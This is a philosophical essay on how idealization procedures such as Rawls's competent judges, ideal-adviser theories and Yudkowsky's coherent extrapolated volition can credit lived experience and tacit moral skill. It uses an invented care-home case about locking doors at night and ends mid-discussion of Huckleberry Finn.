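# Designing idealization procedures that credit lived experience and tacit moral knowledge

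## What an idealization procedure is and how it can favour articulate people

An idealization procedure is a method that starts from people's actual values and works out what those values would be under specified better conditions. These usually include fuller information, more consistent preferences, longer reflection and, in some versions, faster thought. Moral philosophers have built such procedures to explain what is good for a person, or to find principles for settling conflicts between people. The idea goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who compared two options by asking which one a person fully acquainted with both would prefer. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a very powerful AI take its aims from such a procedure, because they distrust any list of goals that programmers might fix in advance.

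Most of these conditions suit articulate reasoners, meaning people who can state, defend and revise moral views in explicit argument. Other people have moral knowledge from living through a situation or from years of practice, and may be unable to put it into an argument. How well they fare depends on how a designer specifies the conditions.

### Why anyone would idealize

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the simplest case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said but has not helped him.

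Wants can go wrong even without a mistaken belief. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith describes Denny, who knows that a $10,000 donation would probably save several lives but is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would want to donate. Carlsmith also describes Ernesto, who is pinned under a boulder and cannot bear to cut off his own hand to get free, though he would want himself to do it if he could reflect calmly.

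Most people accept such cases at once. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies the step. His main target was subjectivism, the view that a person's own desires make things good for her. Enoch compared idealizing to servicing a watch. People change the battery because there is a correct time and the watch may show the wrong one. If the time were whatever the watch showed, they would not have that reason. Similarly, if desires make things good, there seems to be no reason to improve the desires first. A philosopher who improves them to get better answers seems to admit that the right answers exist independently and that desires only track them. Enoch did not think plausible results were enough of a defence, since a philosopher could adjust many different theories to produce them. He allowed that his argument has less force against people who openly propose to revise everyday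 thinking about value.

Sobel (2009) replied on the subjectivists' behalf in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers clean her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They need no prior view about which flavour ought to win, because they only want her to find out what each one is really like. For Sobel, idealizing does the same for larger choices. A woman might long to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. In a sense, she desires the marriage as she falsely imagines it. A desire that would survive an accurate forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, is more truly a desire for the thing itself. Enoch stood by the challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

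Each side of this exchange suggests a test for whether a condition belongs in the procedure. If Sobel is right, a condition is justified when it gives people a truer grasp of what an option would be like. Information passes that test. Skill in argument does not obviously pass it, and neither does consistency, because someone can foresee two outcomes perfectly and still have conflicting desires. (Sobel mentions another defence, that better-informed desires are more rational, but does not rest his case on it.) If there are instead moral facts, as the watch comparison suggests, a condition is justified when it makes people's moral judgements more accurate. A designer would then need evidence to tell whether fluent people are more accurate than silent practitioners on a given question.

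### A care home at night

An invented case makes the conditions easier to compare. The managers of a care home must decide whether to lock the outer doors at night. Several residents have dementia, and last winter one of them walked out in her nightdress. Three people have something to contribute to the decision.

An ethicist can explain why confinement needs a stronger justification than the convenience of staff, and what changes when a resident cannot consent. A resident spent two years behind locked doors in his previous home, and what he learned by undergoing that, rather than by reading or hearing about it, is *lived experience*. A night nurse of thirty years walks one man to the door and back, sits with another until he forgets why he got up, and seldom misjudges what each needs. She cannot state a rule for what she does. She has *non-deliberative moral knowledge*, which she did not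 reach by weighing reasons and which may not be expressible as reasons. The resident may have some too, if what stays with him is a dread that he cannot turn into an argument against locks.

If the managers' procedure lets the ethicist decide which contributions count as knowledge, and nobody can contest her rulings within the procedure, she is a *privileged judge*. A committee or a computer system could hold the same position. So could a form that only has a box for "reasons", if the managers discard whatever does not fit.

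### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls (1951) seeks a reasonable way to decide which of several competing interests should prevail. His method begins with a class of competent moral judges. He collects their considered judgments on real conflicts, then looks for principles that would reproduce those judgments, case by case, if someone applied them deliberately. He selects people who already meet the better conditions rather than imagining everyone meeting them, which makes the conditions easy to inspect.

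A competent judge needs only normal intelligence, because Rawls thinks that ordinary people, and not just brilliant ones, have moral insight. She knows the facts of the case and what an average person knows about the world. She is also reasonable, which Rawls defines by how she handles evidence and argument. She has sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, either because she has experienced the goods in question or because she can imagine what they mean to others. Rawls refuses to define competence by race, class or institution because he regards doing so as the mark of an ideology.

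Under this scheme, the night nurse's unexplained verdict could count against the ethicist's theory. Rawls requires a considered judgment to be intuitive, meaning that the judge did not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles, but he does not require the judge to give reasons for it. If the principles fail to reproduce even one considered judgment, that counts against them.

To qualify as a judge under Rawls's procedure, a person must be disposed to look for reasons for and against each course of action, and willing to reconsider when others present new reasons in discussion. A nurse who simply sees that a man needs to walk may show neither trait in a form that an examiner would recognise. Rawls also treats an interest as something "made articulate by means of an express claim" before the judges, so a resident who cannot frame a claim has put no interest forward. The resident cannot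 judge the matter of his own doors either, because Rawls excludes anyone who stands to gain personally from the decision, but the ethicist, who lives elsewhere, can.

Reflection can also favour articulate people. Rawls allows a principle to overturn a considered judgment when people who compare the two come to feel that the judgment was mistaken. He prefers, but does not require, an explanation of the error. Someone who can explain why the principle fails in her case will probably keep her judgment, while someone who cannot may give it up. An observer could not easily tell whether the second person had corrected an error or lost a piece of knowledge.

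### Ideal advisers

On an ideal-adviser theory, what is good for a person is what an improved version of her would want for her as she actually is. Peter Railton's adviser is fully and vividly informed about the person and her circumstances, makes no cognitive errors, and never fails in instrumental rationality, the fitting of means to ends. None of these conditions requires skill at argument. Railton (1986) points out in *Moral Realism* that people mostly form beliefs by habit, without explicit reasoning about means and ends, and that such habits can count as rational if they serve the person's ends. The nurse's habitual way of reading a corridor at night could qualify.

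The full-information condition favours fluent people when someone has to specify the information. Facts stated in sentences are the easiest to list, and the ethicist's contribution is in that form. The word "vividly" leaves some room for the resident's contribution, though philosophers dispute whether information can include what an experience is like.

Requiring consistency causes more trouble. *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) restates the version from Michael Smith's 1994 book, in which a person's intrinsic desires (wants for something for its own sake) are open to criticism unless they are suitably general and part of a "maximally coherent and unified set". Smith now thinks that account was wrong, but he still holds that some intrinsic desires face pressure towards generality and coherence.

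In the care home, the ethicist believes that staff should never confine an adult who understands the risk, and that they should treat similar residents alike. Anyone applying a consistency test can check whether these two statements conflict with a third and let her resolve any conflict. The nurse let one man into the garden last night and turned back another with the same diagnosis. Her decisions look inconsistent, and perhaps they were, but she may have responded to a difference in how the two men were walking, which nobody has ever written down. An examiner can use a consistency test only to revise or defend what somebody has stated. Without a statement of that difference, the examiner will either correct the nurse towards the general rule or leave her out.

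A defender can fairly answer that whether desires are consistent doesn't depend on how well a person can describe them. An adviser with complete access to the nurse's mind would find the pattern. This defence is harder to make for the demand for generality, which could count against a concern for particular people even when the examiner fully understands that concern.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

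Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), applies idealization to all of humanity. A very powerful AI would model people's minds, work out what they would want under better conditions, and act where the results agree. He uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred, who wants a diamond and mistakenly thinks it is in box A, wants box B. Most clauses of the CEV formula contain a step that could give fluent people more influence.

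| Clause | How Yudkowsky explains it | Where fluency could matter |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Fred learns which box holds the diamond. | Programmers may treat only statable facts as knowledge. |
| "thought faster" | With an extra week of thought, a person finds a simpler way to get a banana. The clause also covers thinking smarter. | Extra thinking helps most where people do their moral thinking in arguments. |
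| "were more the people we wished we were" | Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would reject the plan. | A stated ideal may override a feeling that its owner cannot defend. |
| "had grown up farther together" | The AI models people influencing one another, since nobody grows up alone in a padded cell. | Persuasive people may sway others in the imagined history. |
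| "converges rather than diverges" | Where the future hangs on choices that people have not yet made, the AI leaves options open. | Little, unless fluent people settle their views sooner. |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | Strength and clarity of wishes count, as well as numbers. | Confused wishes carry less weight. |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | People's own wishes govern which of their desires the AI includes. | Much depends on who sets the starting version. |

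A final clause about interpretation lets the process rewrite or replace itself.

The clause about faster thought relies on argument more than the banana example suggests. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference website, describes people thinking as fast as the AI and considering all the arguments. Its example is someone who wants revenge on a rival family until a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations changes his mind. Thirty years of night shifts would also change what a person wants, and Yudkowsky allows for that. He imagines having someone sit and think for a year, and also watching what that person would believe after fifty years of growing up. Those two exercises could give different answers about the doors, and the formula does not specify how much of each the AI should model.

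The rules for weighing wishes raise the most direct worry. Yudkowsky suggests that a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might yield to a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10 per cent, where "muddled" means self-contradictory. Agreement counts for more when people back their wishes with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", and opposition counts for less when it is muddled. The ethicist has settled philosophy and the resident has strong emotion, so the rule can give weight to both their wishes. The nurse, who is calm about the matter and has no theory of it, may have neither.

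Yudkowsky also measures what he calls distance, which depends partly on how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person's present self. The greater the distance, the less influence the wish has. If an ethicist acquired the nurse's skill and came to want the doors open, but could not explain why to her present self, that difficulty would make her new wish more distant, and it would count for less.

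Two features of the essay reduce the worry. Distance and muddle weaken demands for action faster than they weaken warnings, so a resident's inarticulate "no" would lose less force than an equally inarticulate "yes". Yudkowsky also later reclassifies the weighting rules as auxiliary, and they might not appear in the starting version of CEV.

### Extrapolating everyone

A questioner suggested to Yudkowsky that a rare individual's vision might make a better goal than the collective's. Yudkowsky answered that weighting people by wisdom and kindness "smacks of disenfranchisement". If even the best people are not good enough without extrapolation, he asked, "why not extrapolate everyone?"

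This is a good answer to the crude charge that CEV gives extra votes to philosophers. The nurse would receive the same added knowledge and time as the ethicist. In Arbital's version she would also know herself perfectly, so she might at last be able to explain what she does. Because the AI would work from models of minds, people would not lose out merely by speaking poorly. People with inconsistent preferences would not be excluded either. Arbital considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once, or let the eater choose and check that the pizza is not poisonous, whereas refusing to deal with such a person would not help them.

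Still, equal conditions can change people by very unequal amounts. The ethicist becomes a better-informed ethicist. The nurse may end up with a true account of her skill, or with a merely plausible one and less command of the skill itself, and a designer can't tell which from the fact that both people were treated equally. Any procedure that people could run today would also depend heavily on what participants say and write, because nobody can yet measure a nurse's knowledge directly from her brain. And the reply depends on a starting definition of better conditions, which somebody has to supply.

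Yudkowsky favours a stricter rule between human beings. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, even if he has no counterargument. His reason is that humans are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, so an inarticulate person would not automatically have the same protection against CEV that she has against a meddling friend.

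### The designer's five choices

Suppose the care-home managers want a procedure that uses what all three people know. They have five choices to make.

1. **What to credit.** They must decide whether two years behind locked doors taught the resident anything that a good report could not, and whether the nurse's record earns her a say when she gives no reasons.
2. **Whose knowledge to credit.** One former inmate of a locked home hated it. Others may have slept better. The managers need to know when he speaks for them and when he speaks for himself.
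3. **How to take it in.** A written submission suits the ethicist. The resident might do better telling a story, and the nurse might do better if someone spent a week of nights watching her.
4. **How to combine it.** A vote, a discussion and a system of weights could each produce a different answer about the doors from the same three contributions.
5. **Who decides.** When the ethicist dismisses the nurse's judgment as habit and the nurse dismisses the ethicist's argument as talk, the managers can appoint a person or an AI to rule on what counts as knowledge, or they can look for a design in which every such ruling stays open to challenge.

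## What lived experience teaches that more information may not

If a fully informed reasoner would already know everything the resident learned in his two years behind locked doors, the care-home managers can focus on gathering information, and the procedure doesn't need to account for experience separately.

He may have learned three things from the experience. He has evidence about how a locked home works, such as how long people wait for someone with a key. He knows what it is like to wake at three in the morning and be unable to leave. He may also have felt humiliated at having to ask, and through that feeling noticed something was wrong before he could say what. The managers can read the evidence in a report, but philosophers disagree about whether a report could also teach them the other two things.

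### Understanding a wrong from the inside

Daniel Vanello (2025) argues in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* that people who suffer a wrong can understand it in a way that others cannot. He compares Holocaust survivors with historians of the Holocaust. A historian may be able to explain how widespread antisemitism in Europe led to the Holocaust, but her lecture couldn't replace a survivor's testimony, because the survivor can say what the evil means to someone who has to lead a life partly defined by it.

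Vanello's main example is Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University. An eminent scientist brushed against her breasts at work and forced kisses on her in a lift after a Christmas party. She developed back and neck pain, failed to get a transfer and resigned after eight years in the job. When an official asked why she had left, she was too ashamed to describe what had happened and said her reasons were personal. She did not get unemployment benefit.

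Wood had to fit what the scientist did into her sense of who she was. Vanello supposes that doing so caused her pain separate from what she felt at the time, and he claims that this later pain is part of what makes harassment wrong. Someone who has been harassed knows what this pain is like, so she understands one aspect of the wrong firsthand. Others can get closer to her understanding by listening and imagining, but they don't fully reach it.

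Without the claim that the pain is part of what makes harassment wrong, a critic could say that Wood had learned only about her own mind. An ethicist who has never been harassed could accept that claim and rightly count the pain as a reason against harassment, but she might still misjudge how much weight to give it. If knowing what the pain is like changes anyone's decision, it probably does so by changing that weight.

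Vanello also credits some victims with a distinctive ability to draw a general understanding of a wrong from their own histories. On the account he adopts, people first develop a concept such as sexual harassment by meeting, comparing what happened to them and working out which features of the events justify how they feel. Once they have the concept, anybody can learn it. Wood did not have the concept of sexual harassment when the official questioned her.

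Many people who suffer a wrong never manage this. Vanello quotes the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who wrote that people who have suffered evil are "far from equal" in their ability to explain it to the rest of us. A designer who rewarded only this ability would bring back the bias towards articulate people, crediting a resident who can turn his dread of locks into a general case against them but not one who can only say that he dreads them.

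### Emotions that pick out a wrong

Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, put more weight on the feeling itself. They start from what the philosopher Alison Jaggar called outlaw emotions, which clash with what a person thinks she ought to feel. A woman hears a sexist "compliment" and believes she should be flattered, but feels uneasy. Her unease gives her a reason to doubt that belief. Similarly, the resident may have accepted the staff's assurance that the lock kept him safe, yet still felt demeaned by the lock.

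On a weak reading, such feelings only make it easier for oppressed people to find out how their oppression works, and others could learn the same things with more work. Walter and Mossner defend a stronger reading, on which some of this knowledge consists partly in feeling, so nobody can gain all of it by detached reasoning. In an example they borrow from Peter Goldie, a man knows the temperature and the thickness of the ice on a lake, and concludes that the ice is dangerous. Then he slips, hears it crack and thinks of the danger with fear. Goldie held that the man now thinks of the same danger in a new way, rather than just adding a feeling to his old belief.

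Walter and Mossner also argue that people who have lived with harassment recognise the pattern as a whole, while an outsider will miss instances of it. The same remark or touch can be harassment or flirtation, depending partly on how the recipient experiences it. Suppose an outsider has learned from testimony that groping, catcalling and standing too close all count as harassment. She then overhears a man telling a woman that she has a nice smile and should use it more often. The next day, a senior woman tells a junior colleague at lunch that with lips like hers she could get away with anything. The outsider's list of examples covers neither remark, and adding them will not prepare her for the next case, because the cases share no outward description. She may therefore fail to act even when she is eager to help.

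This is convincing about someone who works from a list. But people learn many concepts from examples without ever having a list, and an outsider might learn this way through a long apprenticeship among those affected. Walter and Mossner doubt that volunteering at a shelter would be enough, since the volunteer never lives under the same threat. That is a good reason to think she would not feel what the women there feel, but a weaker reason to think she could not learn to recognise what they recognise.

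An idealized adviser would also have much more than a checklist. If whether a remark is harassment depends on how its target experiences it, an adviser who knew how every target felt would know which remarks were harassment. The recognition argument therefore applies mainly to committees of ordinary people. Goldie's ice example is a harder case for an idealized adviser, but Walter and Mossner concede that even if felt knowledge differs from unfelt knowledge, it isn't necessarily better.

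### Dror's objection and his exception

Both papers respond to the philosopher Lidal Dror. He accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression, but he thinks this is because they have more of the relevant evidence and a stronger motive to look for it, both of which other people could acquire. He imagines Jane, a white expert on anti-Black oppression who knows every descriptive fact about it that she could learn without being Black. Dror grants that Jane does not know how such oppression feels, but he denies that this makes her understand how American racism works any less well. Most claims about oppression, he argues, concern how institutions and people treat others, and an investigator can check those without sharing anyone's feelings. He suggests that social scientists and historians may be best placed to understand oppression, because they can do systematic research,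 while the experience of living under oppression can mislead.

Dror allows one exception, for claims that are true partly because of how somebody feels. The claim that a remark was hurtful is one example, and the person it hurt is the first to know. He keeps the exception small. It matters that she was hurt, and perhaps how much, but not exactly what the hurt was like, and others can use her report as evidence once she tells them.

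Vanello complains that if feelings merely signal that something is wrong, the person who has them becomes a detector "like a smoke alarm". Treating feelings as signals is too thin an account of what Wood understood, but a reliable signal is useful to a designer even when the person can't give an argument. On Dror's view, the resident's dread is evidence about the locks even if he can't explain it, so Dror's small exception serves him better than Vanello's richer account does. The exception also covers a large part of this decision, because much of the harm in locking someone in depends on how it feels to him.

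Michael Hannon, another critic of the strong reading, argues that it is plainly wrong if it means that outsiders can know nothing that the oppressed know, and trivial if it means only that outsiders can't know everything, because nobody fully grasps anyone else's perspective. Walter and Mossner answer by asking what Jane could do if the people who know stopped talking to her. She could work out the mathematics that mathematicians kept to themselves, and she could walk on the ice. But she could not live as a Black person, so she would still lack the knowledge that comes from doing so.

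They also admit that the dispute makes little practical difference, since Dror and other critics agree that catching up may take an outsider more time and labour than anyone can reasonably expect of her. This is right for a meeting next month, where the managers should consult the resident even if an outsider could eventually close the gap. The dispute matters much more in an idealization procedure, because idealization removes the obstacles Dror has in mind, such as missing evidence and lack of time. If he is right, the idealized ethicist catches up with the resident on nearly everything, whereas on Walter and Mossner's view she does so only if the procedure somehow gives her the experience.

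### Giving one adviser many lives

A defender of full information can accept this and say that an adviser is not fully informed until she has had the experience. The defender would then have to explain how the adviser gets the experience and what it does to her. On L. A. Paul's account of *transformative experience*, which Vanello uses, a person can learn what a new type of experience is like only by having it, and having it also changes what sort of person she takes herself to be. Having a first child is one of Paul's standard examples. An ethicist who spent two years behind locked doors would learn what the resident knows, but her concerns might also change.

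Sobel, who later defended idealization against Enoch, called the full-information approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). According to *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author, his argument rests on the premises that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.

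If the first premise is true, the adviser has to live all the lives open to her rather than rely on reports of them. If the second is also true, she can't live them one after another, because a decade of coming and going as she pleased would change how she experienced the years behind locks that followed. Sobel therefore considers an adviser who forgets each life before living the next and recovers all her memories at the end.

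Sobel doubts that this would work either. Suddenly remembering a life, alongside many others, may be very unlike living it. The adviser might remember being content in the locked home and now find that contentment pitiable, with no way to tell which view to trust. The process might also drive her insane. A designer could stipulate that she stays sane, but an adviser tough enough to do so may be too unlike the original person to set the standard for his good. Sobel also worries that, because a person's outlook changes over time, each person would have many idealized advisers, who might disagree. And an adviser used to such a complete existence might conclude that the original person, with his more limited life, would be better off dead.

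Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that an adviser this well informed may no longer speak for the person she advises. Kurt Norlin explained the objection in a 1995 review, using the example of a man who freely points out his friends' faults and has no empathy. To grasp how this makes his friends feel, his adviser needs the empathy he lacks. She will then care about their discomfort, but he may see no more reason to follow her advice than someone who hates chocolate has to order what a chocolate-lover recommends. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser is possible, because fully appreciating a life of sympathy takes a different sort of character from fully appreciating a life of obtuseness. An adviser who could do both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer either life.

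Norlin thought Rosati had shown that the adviser is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. That seems fair, but Rosati's first objection doesn't depend on the adviser being impossible, and it applies directly to the care home. An ethicist changed by two years of confinement may want the doors open, and the ethicist who never went in can ask why that preference should settle anything for her.

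### What can be said for full information

Defenders can require the adviser to know less. Norlin suggests that an adviser need know only what the person herself is capable of knowing, and thinks that Rosati might accept this. The adviser would then remain recognisably the same person as the one she advises. But the less a manager is capable of imagining about confinement, the less her adviser would have to learn about it. Rosati speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person has the available information and is free of emotional distress. Yet the resident's distress may be what he knows, so freeing him of it could remove that knowledge.

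Another reply is that people can want to change. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argued against Rosati that a person's ideals belong among her motivations. If the blunt man wishes he were kinder, an empathetic adviser's advice reflects a motivation he already has. This reply doesn't help with a man who is happy being blunt.

I think using full information is easiest to defend when it serves a practical purpose and doesn't have to define what is good. A definition has to give the right answer in every case, and the problems Sobel raises may be fatal to it. crazy88 and the co-author point out that CEV needs only a reasonably accurate estimate of what people value. They adapt a suggestion from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would model many versions of one person, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and let them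 vote and trade like members of a parliament. No version has to live every life or forget any of them, and versions that disagree can bargain. A commenter on crazy88's essay said that there can't be too many versions, and that only the hardware limits how many can be modelled.

The essay acknowledges three remaining problems. Some members might still judge the original person's limited life too harshly. If some lives can only be judged by living them, no member can compare them all, since none has lived them all. Someone also has to choose the members, and if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, a random choice could produce a majority of mad members.

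This defence gives up the idea that facts alone are enough, because the parliament is useful only if its members have had different experiences. Sobel himself later justified idealizing on the grounds that it gives people an accurate grasp of what their options would be like. That rationale also supports including experience. If someone can grasp confinement accurately only by having undergone it, the procedure has to include somebody who has. The conditions for CEV that Arbital lists do not mention experience. They require people to know everything the AI knows, so whether people would learn what confinement is like depends on whether the AI knows it.

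### How experience misleads

Experience can still mislead. Suppose the resident says he grew to like the locked doors. He may have discovered that he sleeps better when nobody can wander in from the street, or he may have stopped wanting what he could not have. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when someone formed it by adjusting to narrow options. The two kinds of contentment sound alike when he describes them, and further facts about open homes may not separate them, because he could learn all those facts and still not want to live in one. A few weeks in an open home would be a better test, although after two years inside he might find an open door frightening at first.

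In *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression*, Engelstad (2025) collects evidence that adjustment of this kind is common. She cites the psychologist John Jost, who found that 40 to 50 per cent of people in disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show unconscious bias against their own group. This figure alone is weak evidence about what they know, because an unconscious preference is not the same as a false belief about how one's group fares. Her more relevant evidence is that surprisingly many members of marginalized groups hold beliefs that justify the arrangements that keep them marginalized. Such beliefs can be comforting, and people who are tired or short of time may lack the energy to question them.

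Trauma can distort what someone learns from the worst experiences. Engelstad quotes Susan Brison on why women often blame themselves after a sexual assault. Believing that she did something blameworthy can hurt a woman less than believing that someone could attack her anywhere, at any time, because she is a woman. A resident might likewise decide that the staff locked him in because he was difficult. Engelstad argues that victims gain reliable insight through collective effort, which fits the common view that a standpoint takes work to achieve. She does not conclude that victims know less than other people. By talking with others, the resident could learn that the staff had also locked in residents who were not difficult.

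He could also have drawn the wrong lesson from a single case. If his previous home had both locked doors and unkind staff, he cannot tell from memory alone how much of his misery came from each. Several of the residents a lock would protect have dementia, and he may not know what a locked door is like for someone who forgets every few minutes that it is locked. Dror's preference for systematic research is most persuasive here because a researcher can compare locked homes with kind staff to open homes with unkind staff.

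A designer still has to watch for people applying these doubts selectively. Managers who want to lock the doors will find it easy to dismiss one resident's dread as trauma while accepting another's contentment without question. The ethicist has also adapted to her circumstances, having always had her own key.

### Three ways to bring experience in

**Informing the reasoner** is the easiest option. The managers give the ethicist inspection reports, logs of when staff opened the doors, and a written account from the resident. Anyone can check this material, and it can cover many homes. But she will miss anything nobody wrote down, and she may know that confinement distresses people and still give their distress too little weight.

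**Supplying the experience** would address some of that. Each manager could spend a week as a resident on a locked corridor. By the third night they would know how long it takes someone to come with a key. But unlike the resident, they would know they were going home on Sunday. A stay long enough to remove that comfort would cause the managers the same harm they are trying to assess, and if Paul is right, it might change what they care about. An AI simulation might spare them the stay, if anyone could show that it was accurate and that nobody inside it suffered.

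**Consulting people who have had the experience** avoids confining anyone new, but it puts the burden on those who have already suffered. The resident has to relive two bad years to help the managers, who may not believe him. Walter and Mossner call such demands on oppressed people a double burden. The managers also adopt any errors he has made unless they ask others too. Cardiff University's blog post *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* distinguishes between seeking evidence from oppressed people and deferring to them, and allows that social position may be only a proxy for other things that give someone an advantage. The managers could therefore consult people who have lived in different locked homes, including some who were content there, without promising to do what any of them says.

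For the doors, I would combine the first and last of these options, and use a manager's night on the corridor to check what she had imagined. The resident's distress should count even if he gives no reasons for it. If his account differs from the inspection report on how long people waited for a key, the managers can look at the door log, but if it differs on how bad the waiting was, they will have to ask other people who waited.

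## Crediting moral skill that its owner cannot put into words

The resident can tell the managers how the locked doors affected him, but when they ask the night nurse why she let one man out and turned another back, she says only that it was the thing to do. If she is usually right, she has *tacit moral skill*, a reliable ability to see and do what a situation calls for without being able to state the rule she follows. But she may just be sure of herself, in which case the managers would be trusting thirty years of habit. They can't tell which from her answer, because she would give the same one either way.

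### From rules to intuition

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought that people stop using rules as they become very good at something, and so may have no rules to state. *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1991) describes five stages of learning a skill, which are easiest to follow in someone learning to drive.

1. A *novice* follows strict rules about features that anyone can recognise, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
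2. An *advanced beginner* has met enough examples to use cues that nobody can fully define, such as the sound of a straining engine.
3. A *competent* driver notices more than she can handle, so she picks a goal and attends to whatever matters for it. Leaving a motorway too fast, she works out whether to brake or ease off.
4. A *proficient* driver sees at once that she is going too fast, but still has to decide what to do about it.
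5. An *expert* doesn't decide. Her foot lifts off the accelerator.

To show how little experts depend on analysis, the brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at a rate of about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is one player at one game, but it suggests that an expert can still play well with no attention left for calculation.

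They expect ethics to develop in the same way. A child who has learned never to lie tells a killer where her friend is hiding. She feels remorse and adopts a looser rule, which allows lies that prevent serious harm. With enough experience, she lies or tells the truth as the situation requires, without consulting either rule. If this is right, a nurse who is asked on a form for her principles may have stopped using them decades ago. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021), which adds a stage of mastery, compares such people to experienced cooks who struggle to break a familiar dish into steps for a beginner.

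On this account, experts still deliberate in their own way. An expert who doubts her reading of a situation reviews how she reached it, looking for details she ignored, and swaps stories with people who saw it differently. The nurse may therefore be able to tell the managers how a night went even if she can't defend what she did.

The brothers admit that ethics has no obvious equivalent of winning a game or skidding off a road. They answer that an ethical expert does what accepted ethical experts do and approve, a standard they call "circular but not viciously so". Learners must also feel the socially appropriate satisfaction or regret at what they have done. This leaves a serious gap for a designer. In a care home whose senior staff admire whoever keeps the corridor quiet, a nurse could pass through all five stages and become skilled at keeping residents in bed.

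### Does a real skill include an explanation?

Julia Annas, a philosopher who also compares virtue to skill, sets a higher standard. According to *Ethical Expertise* (Stichter 2007), she requires an expert to be able to teach the skill, to grasp principles that unify its whole field, and to "give an account" by using those principles to explain and justify particular decisions. Someone who has picked up a trick by watching others has only what Socrates called a knack.

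Her reason is that a learner needs to understand what she is doing, as she writes in a passage from her 2011 book, *Intelligent Virtue*, quoted in MacIver (2021). A review of the book explains that only a learner who understands her teachers' reasons will decide correctly in new contexts. A nurse who had merely copied her seniors might manage well until she met a resident unlike any they had cared for.

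Annas accepts that gardeners can be experts without being able to state their principles, but says that virtue is different. Stichter objects that this leaves her with almost no examples. The only skill she names that meets all three requirements is medicine, and ancient writers already disputed whether doctors work from principles or from experience. He also cites research on chess players and doctors which suggests that experts are often worse than beginners at explaining their decisions, and often describe a process they didn't use. If pressed to explain a decision, the nurse might likewise give a sensible explanation that doesn't match how the decision was made.

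Stichter's own example shows why people want an account anyway. Patricia Benner, who applied the Dreyfus stages to nursing, interviewed a psychiatric nurse with more than fifteen years' experience who could tell when a patient was psychotic but could not always justify her judgment to a doctor. "But I am never wrong," the nurse said. An incompetent nurse could have said the same, though Benner reports that colleagues respected this nurse's judgment and that she was reliably correct.

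Stichter concedes that people have more reason to demand explanations in morality than in chess, because they disagree about who the moral experts are and because laws and policies have to be put into words. This seems right, and it means the demand comes from the people who must rely on the expert. An explanation is one kind of evidence that she has the skill. The managers can accept other kinds, but they need some evidence, and Annas's worry about new contexts suggests looking for it in those contexts.

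### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, drifts down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes he is wronging Jim's owner, so he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed slave hunters meet him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, finds he can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he despises himself for being weak.

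*Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) sets out Nomy Arpaly's reading of Huck before criticising it. On this reading, Huck takes in evidence throughout the journey that Jim is a person just like him. He never deliberates about this evidence, but he acts on it, and Arpaly thinks he deserves praise for doing so. She and Timothy Schroeder call this *inverse akrasia*. Akrasia is acting against one's own judgment of what is best, and it is inverse when the action is in fact right. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes Arpaly's more general claim that a person can be more rational in acting against her best judgment than in following it. This happens when the judgment itself is irrational.

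A reflective procedure that kept only what survived Huck's explicit reasoning would discard his refusal to betray Jim. Huck believes that Jim belongs to Miss Watson and that decent people do not help slaves run away. These beliefs fit with each other and with what most respectable adults around him think. His refusal fits none of them, and he can give no reason for it. Taken alone, CEV's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" would have the same effect, because Huck wishes he had been brought up to do right, and he thinks that doing right means handing Jim over.

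A defender of reflection can answer that Huck reflects badly, because he holds his principles fixed and tests only his feelings when he could test both. Jonathan Bennett, who brought Huck into the philosophical literature, saw the episode as a contest between sympathy and a bad morality, and thought that people should check their principles against their sympathies. Rawls's procedure would also let a single intuitive judgment count against a principle. Huck also has some basis for a better argument because, as Clarke points out, he already strongly disapproves of owners who split up families when they sell slaves.

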